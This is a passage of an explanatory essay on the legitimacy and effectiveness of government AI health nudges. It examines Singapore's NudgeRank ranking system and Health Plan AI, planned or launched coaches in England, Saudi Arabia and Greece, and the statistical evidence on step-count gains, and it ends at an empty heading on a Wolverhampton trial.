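# Are governments entitled to use AI to nudge how citizens live?

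## What is a lifestyle nudge, and what would make one legitimate?

Singapore's Health Promotion Board, a government agency, uses a phone app called Healthy 365 to encourage residents to take up healthier habits. Between April and June 2023, the app sent some users a message telling them that "9 in 10 active National Steps Challenge participants" in the Board's walking programme averaged 5,000 steps a day, and urging them to move more and join in. *Co-Pilot for Health* (Chiam, Lim and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the message in its account of the trial. People who received messages in the trial had averaged about 4,070 steps a day the week before it began, so the message told a typical recipient that they walked less than 9 in 10 active participants. It did not define "active".

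A nudge is an attempt to change what people do that leaves them free to ignore it. Governments in Britain, Saudi Arabia, Greece and the United States have built or are testing AI tools that prompt people to exercise, eat differently, sleep longer or stop smoking. Whether these tools change how people live is a separate question from whether a government is entitled to use them. A message can raise step counts even if the state has no business sending it, and a programme that every citizen has endorsed may fail to make anyone more active.

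### Nudges and their neighbours

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the word "nudge" its technical sense. *Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008) starts with an imaginary food director, Carolyn, who tries different displays in school cafeterias, putting desserts first in one school and last in another, or placing carrots or French fries at eye level. In this fictional example, moving the food raises or lowers consumption of many items by as much as a quarter. Real cafeterias also have to put the food somewhere, and what children pick depends on where it goes, so a food director cannot simply give them what they would have chosen "on their own".

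Thaler and Sunstein call the setting in which people choose the "choice architecture", and whoever arranges it a "choice architect". The setting includes the order, position, wording and timing of the options, as well as the default, which is what happens if someone does nothing. A nudge is any feature of the setting that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or much altering anyone's financial incentives, and it must be "easy and cheap to avoid". The definition does not require a good purpose. A cafeteria manager could arrange the food to favour whichever supplier pays the biggest bribe, and it would still be a nudge. Thaler and Sunstein defend using nudges to improve people's lives under a separate doctrine they call libertarian paternalism.

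Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, stresses that nobody can escape choice architecture, since every menu, website and street has some design. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that every old city has a layout too, and many grew without a planner, so unavoidable design does not make planning unavoidable. This reply seems right for lifestyle apps. A cafeteria must put the fruit somewhere, but a phone does not have to send its owner an evening message about their step count, so a government that sends one needs a reason.

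The word "nudge" also has more than one meaning. *Rethinking nudge* (Mongin and Cozic, 2018) distinguishes three: an intervention that barely alters the conditions of choice, one that works by using people's lapses of rationality, and one that repairs the damage those lapses do. An intervention that fits one of these meanings need not fit another. The steps message fits the first easily enough, but it is hard to say whether it fits the second. Mongin and Cozic raise the same doubt about letters telling taxpayers that most people in their area pay, because a reader may be following the herd or may be sensibly taking the letter as a warning. Someone who hears that others manage 5,000 steps may likewise reasonably conclude that 5,000 is feasible. So a message can be a nudge in the first sense, which is the usual one, whether or not it gets round people's reasoning.

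Governments have other tools for the same habits, and the objections to one often miss the next.

| Tool | What it changes | A lifestyle example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | What people know | A leaflet giving the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week |
| Nudge | How an option comes before them | Fruit at eye level in a canteen |
| Financial incentive | What they gain by a behaviour | A voucher for reaching a daily step target |
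| Tax | What a behaviour costs them | A tax on candy |
| Ban | Which options they have | No junk food on sale in schools |

Two of these boundaries are blurred. Sunstein counts warnings and reminders as nudges and accepts that some nudges work simply by informing people, so much ordinary health education would count as nudging. But he also insists that a fair objection to defaults may not apply to warnings, which is a reason to distinguish plain facts from facts chosen and phrased to influence someone. *Responding to public health threats*, guidance that Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics issued in 2022 with Covid-19 in mind, draws the line in much the same place. Its "intervention ladder" ranks measures by intrusiveness, from doing nothing to removing choice, and places persuasive messages that present a behaviour as the norm two rungs above providing information. The steps message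 belongs on the higher rung, even though it consists largely of a statistic.

The line between nudges and financial incentives is harder to draw in practice. Users of Healthy 365 earn points for exercise and exchange them for food, grocery or transport vouchers. Another message in the 2023 trial nudged people towards an incentive by urging them to reach 5,000 steps "to unlock rewards daily". In GovInsider's *How Singapore ‘nudges’ citizens to better health*, Zee Yoong Kang, then the Board's chief executive, describes a $5 voucher as enough to get people to their daily target, and mentions participants who would walk hundreds of kilometres to collect $30 worth. Researchers can credit the app's results to nudging only if they hold the vouchers constant.

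In most democracies, taxes and bans need a law, so somebody has to propose them in public and win a vote. An agency can usually send a push notification on its own authority. This matters for legitimacy because the mildness that makes a nudge easier to defend also lets the agency avoid the procedures that would have tested that defence.

### From a seven-person team to a personal message

Britain was the first country to set up a government team for this kind of work, according to the team's chief executive, David Halpern. Halpern (2019) writes in *Finding the 'unicorns'* that the prime minister, David Cameron, and his deputy, Nick Clegg, established the Behavioural Insights Team in Downing Street after the 2010 election. A government press release, *‘Nudge Unit’ forming mutual joint venture* (2014), gave its mission as "enabling people to make better choices for themselves and society",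 which covers two different aims. That year the government turned the team into a company, which it owned jointly with the employees and the innovation charity Nesta. By Nesta's account, the team grew from seven people in the Cabinet Office into a consultancy with more than 250 staff, and has run over 700 randomised trials (experiments that assign people to groups by chance).

Other governments followed. The OECD's *Mapping the global behavioural insights community* counted over 300 institutions in 63 countries applying behavioural science to policy by 2023, more than 200 of them inside governments. Much of their work cost little and treated everyone alike. Zee describes, for example, how the Health Promotion Board handed out name tags at its free public workouts, had trainers split people into groups of three or four, and started a WhatsApp chat for each class. Participation rose by 20 to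 30 per cent in the Board's own study.

Digital services made it possible to reach people individually, at the moment of decision. The OECD's *LOGIC* (2024) reports that Norway's tax administration has a platform that lets its behavioural scientists prompt taxpayers while they fill in their returns. The Healthy 365 app applies the same idea to daily life. Its sleep tracking, which comes with personalised nudges, had reached 780,000 residents by December 2025, according to *Healthy 365 App Sleep Tracking*, an entry in the directory of eMHIC, a digital mental-health network.

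AI changes this practice in three ways. First, each message draws on more personal data. *NudgeRank* (Chiam, Lim and Teredesai, 2024) describes how the Singapore system uses more than 130 markers of users' characteristics and behaviour, such as age band, body mass index and recent steps. Its operators can aim a message at a group as narrow as "Prediabetic Overweight Moderately Active Young Males". Second, the software updates its model every day based on what people did and which messages they opened or rated. Third, the nudges are harder for citizens to examine and challenge. Anyone who dislikes where a canteen puts its fruit bowl can see it and complain, but when messages vary by person and by day, no citizen sees what the others are getting, and last month's arrangement may no longer exist by the time someone asks about it.

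The remaining change is that AI can hold a conversation. Singapore's trial drew on 96 messages that the Board's experts had written beforehand, so an official could have read every template before it went out. A conversational AI lifestyle coach writes its replies as it goes and can answer a user's excuses. Koralus fears that nudging at this scale would become rhetoric that shapes a whole population's thinking without anyone noticing. He also thinks conversation offers a way out, because an AI can ask questions that help people reach their own view. Whether a conversational coach steers people more or less than a fixed message will depend on how its makers build it.

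### Justified, or merely accepted

"Legitimate" has two senses. A use of power is normatively legitimate if it is justified to the people subject to it, and perceived as legitimate if they believe it is. Lawyers and social scientists often mean the second. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that those in power are exercising it rightfully, and cites the legal scholar Richard Fallon, for whom such a belief counts "whether warranted or not". Belief matters because an authority that people do not accept has to rely on surveillance and force. But a government can win acceptance through habit or good publicity, and neither justifies its use of power.

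Sunstein discusses a survey in which Hagman and colleagues asked 952 people in Sweden and the United States whether they found various nudges acceptable. About 83 per cent of the Swedes and 76 per cent of the Americans accepted rearranging a cafeteria so that healthy food was easier to reach. Only 43 to 46 per cent of the Americans accepted schemes that would enrol people as organ donors, or charge air travellers a climate fee, unless they opted out. Sunstein suspects that people object when officials exploit their inattention on a matter that is costly or morally sensitive. This is a useful clue to the ethical problem, but he is clear that survey answers cannot settle it, because people may reject what they ought on reflection to endorse, or the reverse.

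App ratings are weaker evidence still. Users in the Singapore trial opened only 13.1 per cent of the messages the app sent. They marked 11.7 per cent of those they opened as useful and 1.9 per cent as not useful, so the favourable ratings cover about 1.5 per cent of all messages sent. Chiam and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the messages were very well received. Rating a message as useful also doesn't show that a user thinks the government is entitled to send it.

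### Who decided, how, and with what result

The EU wields a great deal of power at some distance from voters, so political scientists who study it have had to think hard about normative legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which a policy has when the people or those they elect decided on it, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve the people. According to Moravcsik and Sangiovanni's *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, Scharpf concluded that the Union's democratic legitimacy rests on policy results, and observed that every advanced democracy already delegates central banking, criminal prosecution and much technical administration to bodies outside day-to-day electoral control.

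A health agency could use that defence too. It has expertise and a public goal, and few voters want parliament to edit its text messages. But the comparison is limited, because a central bank acts on the whole economy through interest rates, while a health agency would be messaging individuals about personal habits such as when they go to bed.

In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt argues that Scharpf's pair, input and output legitimacy, leaves out what happens between the decision and the result. She calls this throughput and judges it by how effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation the governing process is. Input is government by the people, output is government for them, and throughput is government with them. In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019), she describes input as political, throughput as procedural and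 output as based on performance.

Carolyn's bribe shows why procedure needs to be assessed separately from results and authorisation. Suppose the supplier who pays her the most happens to sell carrots. The children eat better, and an elected school board appointed Carolyn, but her decision is still clearly wrong because she made it for a bribe.

The most obvious test of a government lifestyle app is whether it works, and that has to mean more than whether people open its messages. Walking more is a result of some kind, but the state justifies the app by appealing to better health. Thaler and Sunstein would add that the app must make people better off, "as judged by themselves".

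Two further tests concern the individual, who gets little attention in a theory made for the EU. The first is whether the system respects people's judgement by giving them something to reason with, or works only as long as they don't think about it. The second is whether they have agreed to it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health*, the 2007 report that introduced the intervention ladder, recommends minimising measures that have neither individual consent nor a fair procedure that could provide a mandate. This allows a public mandate to replace personal consent, which is reasonable for clean water because no one can opt out alone. An app's operators can ask each user, so they have less excuse for relying on a mandate. Participants in the Singapore trial had consented to the use of their fitness data for personalised messages, but it is harder to say how much steering that consent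 covered.

Legitimacy also depends on procedure, specifically on who controls the content and who is accountable for harm. Whoever chooses the messages decides which idea of a good life to promote to a million phone users, and a ministry, a software supplier or a food company might each choose differently. A prompt to exercise harder is good advice for most people but bad advice for someone with an undiagnosed heart condition. If that person is harmed, whoever is accountable owes the family more than the explanation that an algorithm chose the prompt.

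The last test is who authorised the system. In the Singapore trial, the Health Promotion Board ran the app, wrote the messages and approved the design of the study evaluating them. Chiam and colleagues add that nobody thought further review was necessary, because the trial counted as quality improvement on an existing programme.

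## What have governments built, and how does it choose what to say?

Governments have built these tools in two ways, and Singapore has tried both. In one, health staff write a set of messages and software picks which ones each person gets. In the other, a language model (software that produces text in response to what someone types or says) writes the advice. Officials can read all the prewritten messages in advance, but with a language model they can check only its instructions and source material.

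### Picking from messages that staff wrote

Software called NudgeRank picks the Healthy 365 messages. CueZen, a company with staff in Singapore and Seattle, developed it, and the Health Promotion Board runs it in its own space on Microsoft's cloud. In the published description, Chiam and colleagues, all at CueZen, report that NudgeRank went live with selected test users in July 2022, opened to everyone in July 2023, and has since produced messages for over 1.1 million users a day.

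Staff at the Board first write message templates and give each one a target group and a goal, such as more steps. Of the 96 templates in the 2023 trial, 31 were about steps and 65 about moderate to vigorous exercise.

The software then uses targeting rules to list the messages each user could receive. The rules draw on 130-odd markers, each a yes-or-no fact about the user, such as "steps: 2.5k". Someone who goes from 2,500 steps a day to 10,000 loses one marker and gains another. A rule might reserve one message for people over 60 who walked fewer than 5,000 steps in the previous week.

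The next step is ranking. NudgeRank stores users, messages and markers as points in a network, joined by links that record which markers a user has, which groups a message targets and which messages a user has opened. The network typically has 3.1 million points and 5.7 million links. A graph neural network, a machine-learning model designed for networks, gives every point a list of numbers called a vector. It then adjusts each vector by mixing in those of neighbouring points, giving more weight to neighbours that have proved informative.

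The Board's version does this mixing twice. After the first round, a user's vector reflects their own markers and the messages they have opened. After the second, it also reflects other people who share those markers or opened those messages. Someone who joined yesterday can therefore get a reasonably suitable message based on what similar people opened, even though the software has no record of what they open themselves.

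The score for a user and a message is the dot product of their two vectors:

score = u₁m₁ + u₂m₂ + … + uₙmₙ

Here u₁ is the first number in the user's vector and m₁ is the first number in the message's. The system multiplies each pair, adds up the results, and ranks the message with the highest total first for that user.

This example uses two invented users, Mei and Ravi, and three invented messages: one that compares the reader's steps with other people's, a gentle reminder to go for a walk, and a tip about a free exercise class. Each vector has two numbers, rather than the 32 that the Board's model starts with, to keep the sums short. Mei's score for the comparison is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the other scores are calculated the same way.

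| | Comparison (0.8, 0.1) | Reminder (0.4, 0.5) | Class tip (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei (0.9, 0.2) | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Ravi (0.3, 0.8) | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The comparison ranks highest for Mei and the class tip for Ravi. Nobody labels the numbers in a real model, but here we can think of the first as a taste for competition and the second as a taste for practical information. Chiam and colleagues expect the system to pick up such differences, because some people respond to a comparison with their peers and others to a gentle reminder.

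The message with the top score isn't always sent. The Board set a limit of one message a day. If a user rates a message "not useful", the system removes it for seven days, after which it can return in case the user's tastes or circumstances have changed. Operators can also hold back any message they sent recently, and Chiam and colleagues give seven days as an example. So if Mei marked the comparison "not useful" on Monday, the filter removes it on Tuesday and she gets the reminder instead.

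Three times in ten, the software then replaces the chosen message with one drawn at random from the user's candidates, which gives new messages a chance to be shown and produces fresh data. Ravi therefore has an 80 per cent chance of getting the class tip (70 per cent because it ranked first, plus 10 per cent from the random draw) and a 10 per cent chance of getting each of the others. As Chiam and colleagues describe the process, this draw happens after the filters and covers the whole candidate list. Unless the software checks again, Mei has a 10 per cent chance on Tuesday of receiving the message she rejected on Monday.

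Finally the software fills in the blanks in the template, such as the user's average steps last week, and the app sends the result as a push notification. The app then records whether the user opens and rates the message, and how much they walk afterwards, for the model's daily update. Chiam and colleagues call the messages daily, but they report sending 1.12 million messages to about 85,000 people over twelve weeks, which suggests that each person received roughly 13 on average, or one every six days.

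They also write that a nudge, to be effective, must be "perceived to be coming from a human expert". Human experts do write the messages, but the ranking determines who receives each one and when. A user who takes a message for a professional's judgement of their case is mistaken, in a way that suits the operator.

### What a high score predicts

NudgeRank, as published, ranks a government health app's messages by a score that Chiam and colleagues call a "predicted rating", not by how much each message will improve a person's health. They don't publish the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, so the evidence for what the model learns has to come from how they chose and tested it.

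They sent messages to about 100,000 randomly selected users for four months and recorded which ones each user opened or rated. They then hid a quarter of those responses from the model and tested how well different versions predicted them. Each version was scored on the share of its top three messages for each user that the user had opened or rated, not on how far anybody walked. The best version scored 0.0652, so about one in fifteen of its top picks got any response. A simpler version, which mixed in neighbouring vectors only once, scored 0.0451.

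The model uses step counts to describe the user. If Mei walks less this week, her markers change, and so do the messages she is eligible for, but nothing in the published design treats the fall as a sign that last week's message failed. The present ranker predicts engagement. For future work, Chiam and colleagues propose reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions lead to a goal. A later version could then choose the "next best action" towards a person's health goals.

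They reason that a change in behaviour starts with opening the message. This is reasonable, and the app can count opens straight away, whereas better health may take years to show. But the messages people open most may not be the ones that help them most. Suppose Ravi enjoys reading about exercise classes and already goes to one every week. He opens the reminder less often, but it would get him out on days when he'd otherwise stay in. The ranker will still place the class tip higher. Over a million users, ranking by opens would favour pleasant or alarming messages over duller ones that work better. People who opened more messages in the trial did walk more, but perhaps only because keen walkers like reading about walking.

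Singapore pays people to be active, and messages that mention rewards compete in the same ranking as those that don't. Some people may open a message to see what they can earn, and the ranker treats these opens the same as those from people who want to get fit. The rewards now go beyond shopping vouchers. Yap (2026), in *85,000 residents redeem $4.8 million in MediShield Life premium discounts through Healthpoints*, reports on a health ministry pilot in which people earn points for exercise goals, including daily step targets, and spend them on cheaper national health insurance. The discounts come to about $56 per person.

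Two features of the design limit the damage. First, the model can only choose among messages that the Board's staff wrote, so it cannot learn to shame people unless one of those messages does. If one does and people open it, the model will send it more often. Second, the three in ten messages picked at random amount to a permanent experiment, because the Board could compare how much people walk after each one and find out which are worth sending. Chiam and colleagues mention only that the random messages help the system learn what users prefer.

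This weakens the argument that the system's purpose justifies it. The Board's staff write the messages to improve health, but the software doesn't choose between them on that basis. If an official had to explain to Ravi why he got the class tip, the only truthful explanation would be that he seemed likely to open it.

### Composing the advice

Singapore's newer tool, Health Plan AI, starts from a doctor's health plan for the patient. Under Healthier SG, a national prevention programme that began in 2023, residents aged 40 and over can enrol with a family doctor, who draws up the plan with them. *New AI assistant could help people achieve their Healthier SG health goals*, a Straits Times article republished by Synapxe, the health ministry's technology agency, gives the example of a plan that calls for no more than 10 teaspoons of sugar a day and 100 minutes of low-intensity aerobic exercise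 on three days a week. The patient still has to work out how to meet these goals from day to day.

Health Plan AI generates a seven-day exercise plan with instructions and videos, based on whether users want to exercise alone or in a group, indoors or outdoors, and where and when. Its recommendations come from material the Health Promotion Board already publishes and activities from public bodies such as ActiveSG, according to Synapxe's *Personalised exercise plans on Healthier SG for 270,000 users through AI* (2026), so official content still sets the range of the advice. The tool also screens users for chest discomfort, dizziness, fainting and shortness of breath, and tells anyone who reports these symptoms to see a doctor.

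Healthy 365 sends people messages they didn't ask for. Health Plan AI is much less of a nudge, because its users go looking for a plan, for goals they have already discussed with a doctor. The selection and order of the exercises still influence what people do, though.

The six-month trial began on 27 July 2026. Synapxe and its partners offered the tool to an estimated 270,000 people between 40 and 64 who have a health plan and no chronic conditions, about a quarter of everyone with a plan. The tool relies on users to declare conditions that would rule them out. Excluding people with diabetes or high blood pressure makes the trial safer, but they include many of the people who might gain most from exercise.

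There was little evidence before the trial. Officials from the health ministry and its agencies had tested a forerunner, HealthGuide@Home, which used several AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with little human help) to write and revise diet and exercise plans. They reported the pilot in *Personalised health plan development using agentic AI* (2026). Twenty residents and seven clinicians took part, and both groups rated the assistant significantly better than neutral on four measures.

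Most of the feedback on the exercise plans was positive, and a result this favourable would be very unlikely if opinion were neutral (p = 0.003). The favourable majority for the diet plans could well be due to chance (p = 0.110). The researchers add that most residents had no major concerns, but the p-value for that was 0.941. At best, this means there was no evidence that people were worried, and a group of twenty is too small for that to be very reassuring. A group that small also couldn't reveal a rare danger. Health Plan AI does not yet produce diet plans, but it may in future.

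The larger trial could answer more questions, but its managers have chosen to track usage, user feedback and compliance with safety rules. The first two closely resemble the opens and ratings that drive NudgeRank. The managers' list does not include changes in exercise, so the ministry could make the tool permanent without learning whether people exercise more.

The Department of Health and Social Care is planning an AI Health Coach for England, which would work through the existing NHS Better Health apps and websites on exercise, drinking, smoking, weight and mental wellbeing. In the department's blog post *Exploring the potential of an AI Health Coach* (2025), officials say they will test whether the coach helps people form lasting habits, works fairly for all groups, and can pass users safely to clinical care. Their early research found that many people start a programme to change their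 behaviour and then lose momentum, and they hope AI can help with timely reminders and progress tracking.

Those reminders would combine the two designs. NudgeRank times its messages but uses fixed wording, while Health Plan AI generates its own wording but only when someone opens it. A coach that did both could send unrequested messages about drinking or low mood that no official had read, which is harder to justify than either tool on its own. It could also reach many people, since DHSC estimates that almost 20 million use the Better Health products each year, although it acknowledges that some may be counted more than once. The team is also considering links to the NHS App, which NHS England wants to make the main national channel for prevention, according to Digital Health's *NHS App to become national channel for the ‘shift to prevention’*.

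Saudi Arabia's coach seems to cover the widest range of health questions. Computer Weekly's *Saudi Arabia launches AI health coach to transform preventive care* describes a feature of Sehaty, the national health app, that lets people talk to an AI coach by voice and live video. It draws on their verified medical history and offers "instant, personalised medical guidance". HealthGuide@Home answered only questions on diet and exercise and sent people to a professional for anything medical. Computer Weekly mentions no such limit on the Saudi coach and no trial of its advice. The article has much more on data storage. The data stays in Saudi Arabia under the ministry's control, which protects users' records but does not affect the quality of the coach's advice.

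Greece has put a language model in a health app without having it coach users. Its MyHealth Agent answers questions such as when the user was last diagnosed with flu. According to the Ministry of Digital Governance's *Προσωπικός Βοηθός Υγείας Πολίτη* (2025), the software identifies the type of question, fetches only the records it needs, and answers only from the user's own health file. Protothema's *Digital Health Assistant of MyHealthApp officially presented* (2025) reports that the minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, said at the launch that the agent cannot give medical advice. The agent comes closest to nudging when it shows people the preventive check-ups they haven't yet booked.

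### What is running, and who supplies it

Setting aside the American websites RealFood.gov and America.gov, the tools differ a good deal in how far they have got.

| Tool | Who supplies the technology | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| NudgeRank, Singapore | CueZen, on Microsoft's cloud | Running; open to all app users since July 2023 |
| Health Plan AI, Singapore | Synapxe, with the Health Promotion Board; language model not named | On trial until 27 January 2027 |
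| MyHealth Agent, Greece | The state e-health company IDIKA, on Oracle's cloud | Available since December 2025; "full operation" due in December 2026 |
| Sehaty coach, Saudi Arabia | Google, with Lean Business Services | Ministry has announced its launch |
| AI Health Coach, England | No supplier named | Early research finished in October 2025; prototype ("alpha") phase to follow |

Singapore may soon have another such tool. Tamil Murasu's *ஏஐ சுகாதார வழிகாட்டி* (2026) reported in October that Google and NHG Health, one of the country's public healthcare groups, were introducing an AI guide that gives personal health advice.

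The Greek entry looks contradictory because the reports conflict. An official notice, *Citizen Personal Health Assistant*, told citizens that they could use the assistant from 11 December, and the health-record website's *Announcements* page dates the notice to 2025. Almost a year later, Rethemnos News' *Έρχεται τον Δεκέμβριο ο Ψηφιακός Βοηθός Υγείας στο MyHealth app* (2026) reported that the assistant would be fully operational in December 2026, with telephone access to follow. The most likely explanation is that the first release was partial. It is also unclear how many people use the assistant. About 1.5 million people have downloaded the MyHealth app, according to iefimerida.gr's *Ψηφιακά εργαλεία στην Υγεία* (2026), but that figure covers the whole app, not just the assistant.

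The evidence for Saudi Arabia is a launch announcement at a health exhibition in Riyadh. Computer Weekly's article quotes only the health minister and executives of the two suppliers. It shows that the ministry has publicly committed to the coach, but not how many Saudis have spoken to it or what it told them.

The choice of supplier matters more when software composes the advice. CueZen's program runs inside the Board's own systems, without users' names or addresses, and the company monitors only anonymous totals. Since the Board writes the messages, CueZen can change who receives a text but not its wording. A ministry that relies on Google's Gemini models has less control over the wording. If Google updates the model, the coach may start giving different advice even though the ministry has changed nothing, and officials would find out only by testing it again.

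They would also need records of the tool's output. NudgeRank logs each message it sends. Greece deletes the content of a conversation when the session ends. This is good for privacy, but a citizen who complains about a wrong answer a week later has no official transcript to cite.

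## Do these programmes change how people live?

These programmes seem to have a small effect. In Singapore's 2023 trial, people who received personalised messages for 12 weeks recorded 82 more steps a day than people who didn't, which is less than a minute's walking. When England's health department paid people in Wolverhampton to be more active, the evaluators found either no clear effect or an extra 256 steps a day, depending on which fitness-tracker readings they counted. Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether anyone avoided an illness.

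### Eighty-two steps a day

In the Singapore trial, Chiam and colleagues randomly selected 84,764 members of the National Steps Challenge to receive messages. They chose 84,903 of the remaining members as a comparison group, matched on characteristics such as age, sex and recent activity. Everyone in the trial had uploaded fitness-tracker data in the previous 28 days and was doing less than the recommended 150 minutes of moderate to vigorous exercise a week.

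Both groups kept earning points for vouchers and receiving the Board's mass marketing, so the trial separates the effect of the personalised messages from that of the rewards. Over the 12 weeks, the nudged group averaged 3,829 steps a day and the comparison group 3,747, a difference of 2.2 per cent. The nudged group also did 85.0 minutes of moderate to vigorous exercise a week, compared with 82.8 in the other group, though it was already doing about a minute more at the start.

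The paper's abstract leads with a much larger figure, 6.17 per cent, which comes from a subgroup of 7,436 people, about 9 per cent of those nudged. They had joined the steps programme but not the Board's nutrition programme. They walked less to begin with and gained 179 steps a day, compared with about 72 for the other 77,328 people. Less active people may well have more room to improve, but a government planning to message everyone should expect an increase of about 2 per cent.

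Both groups walked less during the trial than in the week before it, so the messages at best slowed a decline, though Chiam and colleagues describe the gains as increases. The nudged group's daily steps fell from 4,071 to 3,820 by week 12, and the comparison group's fell from 4,065 to 3,736. Some decline was likely because the trial admitted only people who had used their trackers recently, and some of them were bound to lose interest.

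The statistical tests were also lenient. Chiam and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect a gain but not whether the messages put people off. When the result is a gain, a one-tailed test gives half the p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if the messages did nothing) of the usual two-tailed test. The overall result for steps remains statistically significant when its p-value is doubled. For exercise, the nudged group's lead was significant in 10 of the 12 weeks on the one-tailed test, but in only 5 after doubling.

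Missing data is a bigger problem. Healthy 365 receives steps from a tracker only when the user opens the app, so the trial measured uploaded steps, which may not be all the steps people took. The published test statistics can be reproduced only by counting all 169,667 participants in every week, so Chiam and colleagues must have assigned a step count to people who uploaded nothing. They don't say what it was, but zero seems most likely.

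If so, the messages could have raised the average without making anyone walk further. One just told people to "sync your fitness tracker", and tapping any of the messages would open the app. Suppose people who upload their data average 5,000 steps a day. If the messages led 16 more people in every thousand to upload, the group's average would rise by 80 steps, almost the whole effect. Chiam and colleagues acknowledge the missing data as a limitation, and could largely settle the matter by publishing how often each group uploaded.

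About 64 per cent of recipients opened no messages. They averaged 2,491 steps a day, while people who opened three or more averaged 4,445, which Chiam and colleagues see as a "dose response". But keen walkers may open more messages, and each visit to the app also uploads their steps, so we would expect this pattern even if the messages had no effect.

For exercise minutes, the pattern disappears in the full group, where people who opened no messages and people who opened three or more both exercised for about 57 minutes in week 12. The step figures are also hard to reconcile with the main result. Weighted by the number of people in each category, they average 2,975 steps a day, but the main result for the same people is 3,829. Chiam and colleagues must have calculated the two sets of figures differently, and they don't explain how.

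The researchers call the gains "likely clinically significant" and cite research linking an extra 30 minutes of exercise a week to a 31 per cent lower risk of dying from cancer. The messages added about two minutes. Small changes can add up across a population, but only if they are real and last, and the trial stopped after 12 weeks.

All six authors list CueZen as an affiliation. Four were employees, and a fifth, Ankur Teredesai, is its chief executive and a shareholder. The Health Promotion Board took no part in the analysis, and outsiders can't repeat it because the individual records are private. To their credit, Chiam and colleagues published the full weekly tables that made it possible to spot most of these problems.

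### How this compares with other nudges

An effect of 2 per cent would have looked disappointing a few years ago. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled more than 200 studies and estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to medium. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another. Food choices seemed especially easy to shift.

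Within months, Maier and colleagues argued in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022) that the average was inflated because journals prefer positive results and failed nudges often go unpublished. After a statistical correction, their estimate fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. Their title overstates this result, because an average near zero is compatible with some nudges working well, and corrections for unpublished studies depend on assumptions about which ones are missing.

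A better approach is to include unpublished studies, as DellaVigna and Linos did in *RCTs to Scale* (2022). They collected every trial run by two large American nudge units, 126 in all, covering 23 million people. The nudges raised take-up of whatever the agency was promoting by an average of 1.4 percentage points, or 8 per cent. In a comparable set of trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points, or 33 per cent. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Government nudges therefore work on average, but their effects are much smaller than those reported in the journals.

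The Singapore result is small even beside these corrected figures. People's weekly step averages varied so much that 82 steps is about 0.02 standard deviations. One likely reason is that lifestyle nudges target behaviour people have to repeat, such as deciding every day to walk more. Chiam and colleagues cite an American study of 47,000 people in which text messages raised flu vaccination by 5 per cent, but those patients had a doctor's appointment coming up and needed to agree only once.

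### Larger numbers from Singapore

Singapore's earlier evaluations reported much bigger gains, but they covered whole programmes that included rewards and free trackers. The third season of the National Steps Challenge ran for five months from October 2017. People earned 10, 25 or 40 points for walking 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 steps in a day, and could exchange the points for vouchers worth up to $35, according to *Hourly step recommendations to achieve daily goals for working and older adults*.

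*Physical Activity Trends Among Adults in a National Mobile Health Program* (Ang, Edney and colleagues, 2022) estimated that this season added 1,437 steps a day, more than 17 times the effect of the later messages. The study had no untreated group, so it used a regression discontinuity, which fits one trend to the days before a programme starts and another to the days after, and treats any jump between the two as the programme's effect.

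The method works well if nothing else changes at the start date, but here the group of participants changed. People could join at any point, and only 149,220 of the 411,528 people analysed had recorded steps both before and after the start. Once the points began, people also had a new reason to wear a tracker on the days they walked most. The rewards probably did get people walking, because the jump is large, but the estimate of 1,437 is likely too high. The Board's own evaluation, reported in *Can a multi-level intervention approach, combining behavioural disciplines, novel technology and incentives* (Chew, Tavitian-Exley and colleagues, 2021), also relied on a before-and-after comparison of steps.

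Estimates of lives saved depend on further assumptions. *A Nationwide Physical Activity Intervention for 654,500 Adults in Singapore* (Ang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) projects that running the challenge every year for a decade would prevent 6,200 cases of diabetes and 4,930 deaths. These figures come from a simulation that combines the programme's activity data with published research on how exercise affects disease. The paper also projects healthcare savings of S$448 million for a programme costing S$309 million, with a 68 per cent chance that the programme would pay for itself within the health system. The savings would be overestimated if the gains in activity were.

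LumiHealth, a separate programme that the Board ran with Apple from October 2020, has only before-and-after figures. The Health Promotion Board's *LumiHealth programme to conclude on 31 May after successfully helping 377,000 Singaporeans* (2026) reports that users with low activity before they joined increased their weekly exercise by about 54 per cent. Some of that increase would have happened without the app. Many people selected during an inactive period of their lives will be more active when measured again later, a pattern known as regression to the mean. People also tend to join a fitness programme when they have already decided to get fit.

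The Board adds that the reinsurer Swiss Re estimated that mortality would fall by 3 to 13 per cent, depending on the group of users, if they kept up their gains into old age. The programme lasted less than six years, so it is very uncertain whether they would.

The most striking number comes from CueZen. Announcing the renewal of its contract with the Board in 2026, the company said that over 18 months citizens had taken an "additional 44 billion steps". If NudgeRank's 1.1 million or so users were all there for the whole 18 months, or about 548 days, the sum is:

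44,000,000,000 ÷ (1,100,000 × 548) ≈ 73 steps per person per day

The Board says 885,000 people use Healthy 365 each month. Divided among them, the 44 billion steps would come to 91 per person a day, about the same effect as in the 2023 trial. The claimed 243 million extra minutes of exercise come to just under three minutes per person a week, close to the trial's two.

The claim is plausible in size, but CueZen doesn't name the comparison group for its "additional" steps. Because NudgeRank opened to everyone in July 2023, a new estimate would require the Board to have withheld messages from some users, and the company doesn't mention this. It may have multiplied the trial result by the number of users, in which case the 44 billion figure is the trial's 82 steps scaled up, with the same doubt about uploads. If the company compared users with their own earlier activity, the figure has the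 same weakness as LumiHealth's.

### Paying people in Wolverhampton

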